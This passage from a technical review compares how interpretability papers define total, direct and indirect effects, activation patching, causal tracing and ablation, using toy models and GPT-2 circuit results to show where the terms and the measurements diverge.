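Now let $z$ be the value that $Z$ takes on the prompt $u$, and $z'$ the value it takes on another prompt $u'$. Setting $Z$ to the value it already has changes nothing, so the second term is just $Y(u)$, and

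$$TE(z \to z') = Y(u \mid do(Z = Z(u'))) - Y(u).$$

To compute the NIE, Vig keeps the prompt at $u$, gives the mediator the value it would have had on $u'$, and compares the output with $Y(u)$. This comparison is the right-hand side of the same equation. If the two groups used the same prompts, component and measure of output, their numbers would differ only because Vig divides by the starting value.

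In the toy model both are 5, but the rest of the vocabulary comes apart:

| Term | The input $x$ is the cause and $A$ the mediator | $A$ is the cause and $B$ the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 10 | 5 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 2 |
| Indirect effect | 5 | 3 |

The left column repeats the results for a change in $x$ from 0 to 1. In the right column, $x$ stays at 0 and only $A$ changes. Moving $A$ to 1 adds 2 directly and 3 through $B$. The "total effect" of $A$ in the right column is the "indirect effect" of $x$ in the left column, because both include everything that $A$ transmits.

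The equivalence holds only when the new activation comes from another input. Researchers also remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average over many prompts, and the component may not take that value on any prompt. When it doesn't, McGrath's total effect is still well defined, but it is not the NIE of any change to the text. This is a good reason to treat the component as the cause. McGrath and colleagues, however, took their replacement activations from 15 other prompts in their dataset, so each of their measurements can also be read as an NIE, for the change from one whole prompt to another.

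Vig's choice also has an advantage. If the edit is the cause, we can compare a neuron's indirect effect with the total effect of the edit, and ask how much of the bias would appear if only that neuron responded to the edit. A component's total effect doesn't provide this comparison, because knowing that $A$ has a total effect of 5 does not tell us that the input has an effect of 10.

Papers often describe a component's effect as indirect, and what this means depends on what is treated as the cause. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word in a model's instructions (for example, from one kind of student to another) and patched components to see which of them carried the change into the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that patching the early MLP layers had a large total effect and no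 direct effect, and concluded that the effect of these layers is "purely indirect". This is a finding only if the layers are treated as the cause. If the changed word is the cause, any effect that passes through a layer is indirect by definition, so the experiment could not have shown otherwise.

Poonia and Jain cite Vig and Meng for the method and Pearl for the split into direct and indirect effects, but they use "total effect" in McGrath's sense. They compute the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, so it includes any interaction between the two routes, as in Pearl's framework. They explain this calculation and so define the terms for their own paper, but the works they cite define the same terms differently.

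### A definition that does not match its description

McGrath's third definition has a more serious problem. For the indirect effect of changing $Z$, they put $Z$ back to its original value $z$, set the downstream variables $M$ to new values $\tilde m$, and compare the output with the original:

$$IE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z, M = \tilde m)) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z)), \qquad \tilde m = m(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the other prompt, so the formula gives the downstream variables the values they take when the whole prompt is different. To measure the effect of $Z$ through these variables, we need the values they would take if $Z$ were set to $z'$ and the prompt stayed the same, which are $\tilde m = m(u \mid do(Z = z'))$.

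The difference doesn't appear in the original toy model because $B$ depends only on $A$. Suppose instead that $B$ also depends on the input, so that $B = A + x$, and the formula for $Y$ is unchanged. At $x = 0$, everything is 0. On the other prompt, $x' = 1$, we get $A = 1$ and $B = 2$.

| How we choose the new value of $B$ | $B$ | Indirect effect of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| As printed: the value of $B$ on the other prompt | 2 | 6 |
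| Changing $A$ alone | 1 | 3 |

The extra 3 comes from the input's own arrow into $B$, not from $A$. The total effect of $A$ is still 5 and its direct effect is still 2. Since nothing in this model multiplies $A$ by $B$, the direct and indirect effects should sum to the total, so the indirect effect should be 3, not 6. Real transformers resemble this second model much more than the first, because later components read a residual stream that holds contributions from the input and many other components. The printed formula could even give $A$ a nonzero indirect effect through a later component that doesn't depend on $A$.

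This looks like a slip in the notation. McGrath and colleagues write that the indirect effect measures what a unit does "via downstream units", and they describe $\tilde m$ as the "ablation values" of those units. Elsewhere they use "ablation run" for a run in which they replace one layer's output and the rest of the network responds, which would give the value 3. It is still an error, because the formula contradicts the explanation printed under it. The error does not affect their conclusions, because their experiments compare direct and total effects and never use this definition, but it could mislead someone who wrote code from the formula.

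### Keeping the input as the cause

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the technique of Wang and colleagues but again treated the input as the cause. They say that replacing a node's value with its value on a second input measures what the mediation literature calls the natural indirect effect through that node. To measure effects through paths as well, they copy parts of the network until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. An experimenter can then change the input along one path while leaving it alone on the others. Pearl called the effect of such a change a path-specific effect.

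The toy model has three paths from $x$ to $Y$. One goes straight there, one goes through $A$, and one goes through $A$ and then $B$. If we give them separate copies of the input, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the output becomes

$$Y = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 4x_1x_2.$$

Changing one copy at a time from 0 to 1 gives 1, 2 and 3. The first is the NDE of the input when $A$ is the mediator. McGrath and colleagues call the second the direct effect of $A$ and the third its indirect effect through $B$. Changing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together gives 5, the contested number, and changing all three gives 10. Researchers who patch in activations from a second prompt can therefore express every quantity in the earlier table as an effect of the input, provided they name the paths. "The effect of $x$ through $A$ but not $B$" is longer than "the direct effect of $A$", but less ambiguous.

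### The split in 2026

Researchers still have not settled on one vocabulary. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) state that activation patching, the general name for copying an activation from one run into another, estimates a component's NIE. They use the later convention for "NIE", in which the cause is already in its new state. Patching the corrupted activation into the clean run then gives the NIE, and the reverse gives what they call the pure indirect effect. In the toy model, with $x = 1$ as the clean input, these are 9 and 5. A footnote explains that Pearl used "NIE" for the pure indirect effect, so their usage is also a legitimate local definition. In McGrath's terms, both numbers are total effects of $A$, the first at $x = 1$ (where the sign is negative, since the patch lowers the output) and the second at $x = 0$, so even "the total effect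 of $A$" is incomplete unless the prompt is specified.

The other name, "total effect", appears on a website about interpretability methods. Mechanistic Validity's *A06 — Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)* describes activation patching as a measure of the "total effect of ablating a component" and presents mediation analysis as a step beyond it. But its formula for the natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the input at $x$ and gives the mediator its value on $x'$, which is activation patching with a second prompt. The contrast would be fair if "ablating" meant setting an activation to zero. Under the page's own formula, the NIE and the patching score are the same number, so mediation analysis cannot reveal indirect effects that patching misses, although the page claims it does when a head's contribution is spread over several paths.

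The site is a useful example of the vocabulary in circulation, but it should not be treated as an authority. It describes a 2021 paper on grammatical agreement as one on factual knowledge. It also gives $TE = NDE + NIE$ as a general rule, using Pearl's versions of both effects, but in the toy model the total effect is 10 and the sum is 6. This error undermines the page's advice that most of the effect bypasses the component if the NIE is less than 30% of the total effect. In the earlier example, the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The total effect is 1 and Pearl's NIE is 0, so by this rule most of the drug's effect bypasses aspirin. But the NDE is also 0, and the patient would not be cured without the aspirin.

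Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a third label in *HydraHead*, where they patched attention heads in a language model to decide which of them needed a compute-heavy form of attention and which could use a lighter one. They write that activation patching measures each component's "direct effect" on the output, and that all other components stay at their clean values during the patch. The name is right only if they froze every later component, which is not what most researchers mean by activation patching. Usually later components are left to respond, and then the name is wrong. In the toy model at $x = 1$, setting $A$ to 0 lowers the output by 6 if later components are frozen and by 9 if they respond. The wording could describe either procedure, and which one they used affects which heads would count as important.

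Surveys can spread a usage further than any single experiment. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the output of a normal run minus the output after setting a mediator to some alternative value, and they cite Pearl, as well as Robins and Greenland. The alternative value may come from another input, or it may be an average or zero. Pearl's definition requires a second state of the cause, which their formula lacks when the value is an average or zero. They print the formula, so readers should not be misled about what to compute, but the citation suggests that the older definition covers all three cases, when it covers only the first. Here "indirect effect" has clearly drifted to mean roughly "what changes when we alter something in the middle".

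A new name can also prevent confusion. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examines which heads send information to which others. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it does not freeze the components in between, and it calls its version "total-effect path patching". The paper warns that the score measures one head's effect on the output as mediated by another, including routes through intermediate components, and does not establish that the two heads communicate directly. It also makes clear that the sender's effect on the receiver is total, while its effect on the output is mediated.

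### Abbreviations that collide

Papers about patching often use ATE for "average total effect", as Meng and colleagues do. In most of statistics, ATE stands for "average treatment effect", the mean difference between outcomes with and without a treatment. If the treatment is restoring the subject of Meng's prompts, both readings give 18.6 points. But a statistician might reasonably take the restored state as the treatment and expect "ATE" to mean the 8.7 points that Meng and colleagues label AIE, for "average indirect effect".

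Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use ATE for "average total effect", but they average a measure of dissimilarity, such as the absolute difference between two outputs. If changing the input raises the output by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the average treatment effect is 0, but their ATE, using absolute difference, is 1. They define the measure in their paper and discuss how effects of opposite sign can cancel, but the abbreviation would be ambiguous if quoted without that definition.

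*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses the term "causal indirect effect" (CIE). The experiment gives a model examples of a relation such as opposites, scrambles the examples in a corrupted prompt, and inserts a head's average activation from clean runs. Replacing "natural" with "causal" is apt, whether or not it was intentional. The effect is not quite a *natural* one, because an average over many clean runs is not the value the head would have taken on the matching clean prompt.

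The abbreviation most likely to cause trouble is NIE itself. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, uses it for "normalized indirect effect". Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They then gave the model statements about the meanings of Spanish words and had it label each one TRUE or FALSE. While it processed a false statement, they added the direction to its activations. If $D$ is the average of the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, their score for making false statements look true is

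$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the shift did nothing, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the shift scored 0.77 when its direction was the average activation for true statements about cities minus the average for false ones. It scored 0.13 when the direction came from logistic regression on the same statements.

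The numerator resembles an indirect effect and the denominator a total effect. Normalising the toy model's results this way would turn its natural indirect effect of 5 into 0.5. The numerator is also not a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because the shifted activation is the original plus a fixed vector and may not match the activation that any true statement produces. A reader who expands "NIE" as "natural indirect effect" will therefore get both the scale and the intervention wrong. The definition is printed in full and applied consistently, so the shared abbreviation is confusing but not a mistake. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) still uses the same name and formula to report how far eight models could be pushed from literal to metaphorical readings.

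*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses NIE to mean "normalized interaction effect". It also shifts activations along a direction, but uses a regression to separate the change in the log-probability of correct tokens from the change that the shift causes in all tokens. The NIE is the absolute difference divided by the residual standard deviation, so it can exceed 1, and it does not involve a mediator. An NIE of 1 here means that correct tokens moved by one standard deviation more than the others, whereas in Marks and Tegmark's paper it means that the intervention completely reversed the model's labels.

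## Activation patching, causal tracing and ablation

Copying an activation from one run into another gives the number that Vig and colleagues called an indirect effect and McGrath and colleagues called a total effect. This operation is variously called activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Some writers treat these names as synonyms. Others use them for different experiments, which can give different results about whether a component matters.

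### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the usual steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one key respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to patch, for example the outputs of the MLPs.
3. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save its activations.
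4. Run the model on the other prompt, the destination, but overwrite one activation with the saved value and let the later layers respond.
5. See how the output has changed, for example in the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
6. Repeat for every activation of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. If the source prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates where the model stores the language of the text. If the two prompts end in "the city of" and "the country of", it locates where the model selects which fact about the Colosseum to recall. A component that represents only that the sentence is about a location has similar activations on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching it from one to the other changes little.

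Researchers usually reduce the output to a single number $m$, the metric. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. When they patch a clean activation into a corrupted run, they often report the share of the lost performance that returns:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

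A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The "corrupted" input may be ordinary text. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, the corrupted input is usually the less preferred of two answers.

### Where the names came from

In 2020, two groups copied activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. One of them, Vig and colleagues, called their work causal mediation analysis, although patching measures only one of the effects in that framework.

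The other group, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), introduced the "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied the language model BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They hypothesized that BERT stores the relation between two words, such as "trees" and "elms", at a particular location and uses it to reach an answer. In their example, the sentences contain a negation, so a statement about trees entails the same statement about elms. They replace the stored relation with the one from an example about pugs and dogs, where the narrower word comes first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral". An interchange intervention therefore tested a specific prediction, whereas many later researchers patch every component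 in turn to see which ones matter.

Meng and colleagues used the name "causal tracing" for their 2022 method, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores some of the model's internal states. The term "resampling ablation" comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method that tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activations that should not matter if the explanation is true. An appendix defines the replacement as the component's activation on "a randomly selected input in the dataset", so resampling ablation doesn't need a corrupted prompt.

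### How two of the names moved

The researcher Neel Nanda has defined these terms at least three times. Nanda first did so in December 2022 in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which mistakenly credited activation patching to Meng's paper. Both groups had copied activations between inputs two years earlier. Nanda discussed the terminology again in February 2023 in *Attribution Patching*, a long post on a faster approximation to patching, and republished that discussion separately on 4 June as *How to Think About Activation Patching*. The third set of definitions is in Nanda's 2024 paper with Heimersheim.

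| Text | Activation patching | Causal tracing | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, December 2022 | clean into corrupted | the version with noise | value from a random other input |
| Nanda, 2023 | either direction | clean into corrupted | corrupted into clean |
| Heimersheim and Nanda, opening | replacing internal activations | another name for patching | another name for patching |
| Heimersheim and Nanda, table of methods | either direction | clean into corrupted, or the version with noise | corrupted into clean |

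Nanda acknowledges the inconsistency. The glossary says people often use "causal tracing" and "activation patching" interchangeably, and adds "sorry!" *Attribution Patching* opens with "Activation patching (aka causal tracing)", although it later defines causal tracing as only one direction of patching. Nanda calls these later definitions "current preferred terminology", but admits, "I often say activation patching when I should maybe say causal tracing".

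The 2023 definitions are legitimate as local definitions, but the meanings of both terms had changed. "Causal tracing" no longer required noise, and "resample ablation" no longer required a random input. Heimersheim and Nanda's opening list accurately reports usage, because they claim only that researchers also refer to patching by these names. The list is still ambiguous, since anyone who takes the names as equivalent will conclude that causal tracing and resample ablation are the same experiment, while the table in the same paper shows them running in opposite directions. In a footnote, they recommend avoiding "causal tracing" because it has two meanings, but they do not mention "resample ablation", which has the same problem.

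An online tutorial's *Glossary* still uses the older sense of resample ablation, defining it as using the value from "a random different input". "Activation patching" does not specify a direction either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, both define it as copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. *reward-lens* describes it as corrupted into clean, "or vice versa, or with zeros". *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) uses the name more broadly, for four methods that steer a model's behaviour, but cites for it a paper by Zhang and Nanda in which patching means copying an activation from another run.

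### Why direction matters

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising, whether or not the experiment involves any noise. Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, and write $m(x; A(x'))$ for the metric when the prompt is $x$ but component $A$ has the value it takes on $x'$. The two measurements are

$$\text{denoising} = m(x'; A(x)) - m(x'), \qquad \text{noising} = m(x) - m(x; A(x')).$$

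These are the pure and total indirect effects of the change from $x'$ to $x$, which were 5 and 9 in the toy model. They can differ much more. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with components $A$ and $B$ that feed into a third, $C$, which controls the output. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Output when we denoise $A$ | Output when we noise $A$ |
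|---|---|---|
| $C = A$ AND $B$ | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| $C = A$ OR $B$ | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |

In the AND circuit, denoising $A$ has no effect because $B$ is still off. A researcher who denoises one component at a time finds only $C$, while one who noises them one at a time finds all three. In the OR circuit the results are reversed, because either input is enough on its own. The paper's text on the OR circuit twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising", but the conclusion that follows is correct.

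Researchers therefore say that denoising finds activations *sufficient* to restore a behaviour and that noising finds those *necessary* to maintain it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda regarded sufficiency as "much stronger evidence than just mattering". The 2024 paper instead says that the choice between noising and denoising depends on the situation. That seems better, since nobody knows before the experiment whether a circuit is more like AND or OR. Real networks contain both. A head that needs another head's output behaves like part of an AND circuit, and a head with a backup like part of an OR circuit.

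### What "sufficient" and "necessary" leave out

A clean activation depends on every earlier component that helped produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising patches the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words. This restores the answer, so the neuron counts as sufficient, but its activation has that value only because the head copied "Nobel" in the clean run. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and both word embeddings. In the extreme case, patching the clean final residual stream at the last token restores the clean output in any transformer, so the result gives no evidence of how the model produced that output.

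In activation patching, causal terms also apply only to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two people. Components that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country do the same thing in both runs, so patching cannot find them, even if they are necessary for the answer.

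A component can get a high score without supplying the right answer. Nanda gives the example of two prompts about John and Mary with opposite correct answers, where the logit difference is $x$ in the clean run and $-x$ in the corrupted one. A patch that only removes the model's preference brings the difference to 0, which gives a normalised score of 0.5. The component then appears to restore half of the behaviour even if it carries no information about the right name.

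A paper that reports a component as sufficient has shown roughly that restoring the component brought back most of the clean result on these prompts and by this metric, with the rest of the network in its corrupted state. In logic, a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome whatever else is true. The narrower use is a legitimate local definition, but the word's everyday meaning makes it easy for readers to forget the conditions.

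### Noise or another prompt

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results of denoising depend on these choices. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding Meng's Gaussian noise and replacing the key words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had found that the middle MLP layers were decisive. They saw the same clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but it was barely noticeable when they swapped words instead. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They do not conclude that the peak is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks on another model, swapping words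 gave the sharper result.

Zhang and Nanda also tried to rediscover the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts about two people such as John and Mary. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, the two corruption methods led to different heads being detected, and most combinations of method and metric found at most one of the three heads in layers 9 and 10 that write the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first mention and the other name instead, almost every method found all three.

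Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. On clean prompts, the three name-writing heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Under noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda also restored the clean activations of the earlier heads that determine where these three attend. The normalised logit difference returned to 1.04 after a word swap but only to 0.49 after noise, so restoring the same activations was sufficient only after the word swap. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Meng and colleagues had reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng's team used, the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

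The choice of metric also affected which heads were detected. Two heads in Wang's study work against the right name. After the word swap, the model gave that name an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points on average. A harmful head counted as detected only if patching it lowered the probability by at least 2.7 points. Patching one of the two lowered it by only 2.2, so that head was missed. The logit difference has no such limit, and both heads were detected when it was the metric.

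Zhang and Nanda also examined Meng's practice of restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from patching the same layers separately. The peak belongs to the whole window, so attributing it to the middle layer would be an error.

They recommended word swaps and the logit difference where possible. Their largest model had about 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they left noising for later work. Research from 2026 has mostly extended their findings to new settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* repeats the advice about metrics, saying that a logit difference is often more informative than the probability of one token. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count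 letters using three corruptions of "The number of a's in apple is". One changes the word, one the letter and one both, so the experimenters can vary the letter being counted separately from the word it is counted in.

Word swaps also limit which questions researchers can ask, because patching by position requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with damaged text, therefore excluded word deletions and insertions from its patching experiments. It kept only replacements and misspellings, and dropped examples where these changed the token count.

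The clearest recent support for Zhang and Nanda's main point comes from models that process images. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested 15 kinds of image damage, with 100 images for each, by patching activations from the undamaged image into one part of the image encoder at a time. In one model, patching the first MLP repaired most of the harm from blur and similar damage, but the component where patching helped most depended on the kind of damage. In another model, that component was at the very end of the encoder.

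The paper treats the restored share as an upper limit on what any correction to that component could achieve, on the grounds that the clean activation is the best possible correction. This limit holds only for methods that try to reproduce the clean activation. Suppose the output is $A + B$, and $A$ and $B$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring $A$ to 1 recovers half the output, but setting it to 2 recovers all of it.

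### Zero, mean and resample ablation

"Ablation" is just as broad. Heimersheim and Nanda first define it as zeroing out activations and contrast it with patching, but later say that zero and mean ablation can be seen as kinds of patching. The tutorial *Glossary* defines ablation as removing a component's contribution "entirely", but then allows replacing it with a zero, a mean or a resampled value. graphpatch's *What is activation patching?*, the documentation for a code library, calls ablation "nearly identical" to patching. The code is nearly identical, since both overwrite an activation and differ only in the new value, but the choice of value can change the result enormously.

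Suppose a component's activation $a$ is 100 on half of all inputs and 102 on the other half. The rest of the network computes $y = a - 101$. On our prompt, $a$ is 102 and the correct output is 1.

| What replaces the activation | New $a$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −101 | 10,404 |
| The mean over all inputs | 101 | 0 | 1 |
| The value from a random input | 100 or 102 | −1 or 1 | 2 on average |
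| The value from a contrasting prompt | 100 | −1 | 4 |

The last two rows are the older and newer meanings of "resample ablation", and here the error is twice as large under the newer one. Zero ablation causes a very large error because the rest of the network relies on $a$ being close to 101. Nanda's glossary makes the same point with an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. It also gives a case in which mean ablation fails. If the activations always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which the network never produces.

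Redwood Research preferred resampling for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter. *Causal scrubbing* argues in its appendix that zero and mean ablation can put the network in an unnatural state, which can raise or lower measured performance. Suppose setting an irrelevant component to its mean happens to increase a model's estimates. The component will appear to help on data where the estimates were already too high and to do harm where they were too low.

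The third objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation the model may rely on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model trained with dropout, which switches off random activations during training. The model normally uses modules $M_1$ and $M_2$, but if $M_2$ is switched off, $M_3$ takes over. Zero ablation of $M_2$ triggers this backup, so performance hardly changes and $M_2$ appears irrelevant. Resampling leaves $M_2$ active but gives it information from a different input, so performance drops. Redwood Research concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

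Resampling inserts information about another input, so when performance drops, the cause may be the loss of the right information or the presence of the wrong information. An engineer who wants to know whether they can delete a head to save computation should use zero ablation, because zeroing the head's output has the same effect as deleting it.

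## Interaction and self-repair in a component's measured effect

Ablating a head can leave a model's answers unchanged even when the head contributes to them. Researchers often read a patching score as "the contribution of this component", but that reading is safe only if the score would stay the same whatever the rest of the network was doing. In language models the score often depends on the rest of the network, because a component's effect can vary with the state of other components (interaction) and because later components can offset the loss of an earlier one (self-repair).

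### The gap between noising and denoising

If a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, noising and denoising can give different scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the interaction, or INT. With $x$ as the clean prompt, $x'$ as the corrupted one and $A$ as the component,

$$\text{INT} = m(x) - m(x; A(x')) - m(x'; A(x)) + m(x').$$

In the toy model this is the 4 that separates 9 from 5.

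The formula comes from working out what each procedure estimates in a transformer. Every component has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past it and other heads in the same layer also write to the stream. Denoising changes what the component writes and leaves the bypass in its corrupted state, which gives the pure indirect effect (Pearl's NIE). Noising measures the component while the bypass is in its clean state, which gives the pure indirect effect plus INT. A positive INT means the component matters more when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt, and a negative INT means it matters less.

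The paper also states that INT "has been present in every activation patching study". This contradicts the paper's own proposition, because denoising studies, including those of Vig and Meng, measure the pure effect. But a denoising score also depends on context, so "the contribution of $A$" is ambiguous unless the prompt is specified.

### When interaction is negligible

Let $\delta_A$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. The later layers turn the residual stream into the metric, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of that function over the states involved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

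$$\text{INT} = \delta_A^\top \bar H\, \delta_B.$$

The size of INT is therefore at most the product of the two distances and the greatest curvature. If using more similar prompts halves both distances, this limit falls to a quarter. If the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range, the curvature is zero, so INT is zero at any distance.

Their experiments fit this. For each task, they ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising score and by denoising score, then compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On Wang's prompts about Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated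 names was 0.15. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about the heads that matter, because they also cover the many heads with almost no effect, whose order may be mostly random.

Interaction is also rare in the artificial transformers that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects usually add. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component. A method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained model with large interactions.

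### Heads that one score hides

The clearest cases come from the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the circuit's 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt of each pair. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. All figures are changes in the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising | Noising | INT |
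|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | writes the right name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | writes the right name | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | backup for the name-writing heads | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L8H6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

A researcher who only noised components would conclude that L9H6 harms the model's performance, although it supplies the right name. The four backup heads that most resemble the name-writing heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising misses other heads, such as L5H5, which passes on information about a repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name for later heads to act on, so restoring L5H5's clean activation there does almost nothing. Both scores are correct, but each leaves out heads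 that Wang's circuit needs.

Scores for single components also don't predict the effect of ablating a group. Ablating the 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.4 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.1, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

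Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat INT as a diagnostic that researchers should examine beside the score, and do not recommend subtracting it to get a cleaner score. A large value is a sign that a conclusion depends on the prompt, or that ranking components one at a time will miss something. Computing INT takes little extra work for anyone who has run both noising and denoising, because they already have the four outputs in the formula.

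But INT does not identify which components interact. A negative value for a backup head suggests that the head performs the same function as the name-writing heads and should matter more without them. Yet ablating the name-writing heads barely changed the noising scores of three of the four backup heads just mentioned. The same ablation raised the noising score of L10H2, another backup head, from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT is only −0.07. Finding such interactions requires ablating components in combination, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all.

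Interaction between two heads can be small even in this circuit. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether the effect of a name-writing head changes when an earlier head that steers its attention changes. They forced the name-writing head's output to chosen values, first with the earlier head in its clean state and then with it altered. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its usual size, though the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. Changes were also small in a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts. These results are compatible with the table, because INT compares two states of the whole bypass, not of one head. Forcing the output also removes the earlier head's main route of influence, which is changing what the name-writing head writes.

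### Why Vig's attention heads nearly add up

Vig and colleagues had concluded that attention heads work mostly independently. They changed "she" to "he" in sentences about two people with different occupations, and patched the attention from that pronoun to the rest of the sentence. Patching all the heads at once gave nearly the same indirect effect as patching each head separately and adding the results. The two figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which requires little interaction between the edit and the heads.

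Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the edit. Swapping one pronoun barely changes the component or its bypass, so the formula allows little interaction. Vig's patches also replaced only the attention from one word, not the heads' whole outputs.

The two papers also test different kinds of additivity. Suppose the output is $x(A + C)$, where $A$ and $C$ are heads. At any fixed $x$, the effects of the two heads add exactly, so a comparison like Vig's would show no interaction. But each head's effect is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so both have a nonzero INT.

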